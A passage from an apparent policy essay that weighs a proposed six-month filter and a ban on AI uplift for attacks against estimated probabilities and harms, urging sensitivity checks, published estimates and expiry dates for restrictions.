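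Policymakers should also check whether the conclusion changes when the numbers do. In the example, the filter is no longer worthwhile if the probability is 2% instead of 5%, or if serious attempts happen every ten years instead of every five. Supporters of the filter should admit that it is a close call. The case against the ban is less sensitive to the estimates, because at 5% the ban would not be justified even if the harm were three times as large.

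Better evidence of uplift will not make people agree about how bad an attack could be. Someone who thinks a successful attack could kill millions will still accept restrictions that others find excessive. Publishing the numbers at least lets critics dispute each one. An expiry date also helps, because temporary restrictions are easy to renew out of habit. Officials could announce on the first day of the six-month filter that it will end unless the probability is still above 3% after the trial.
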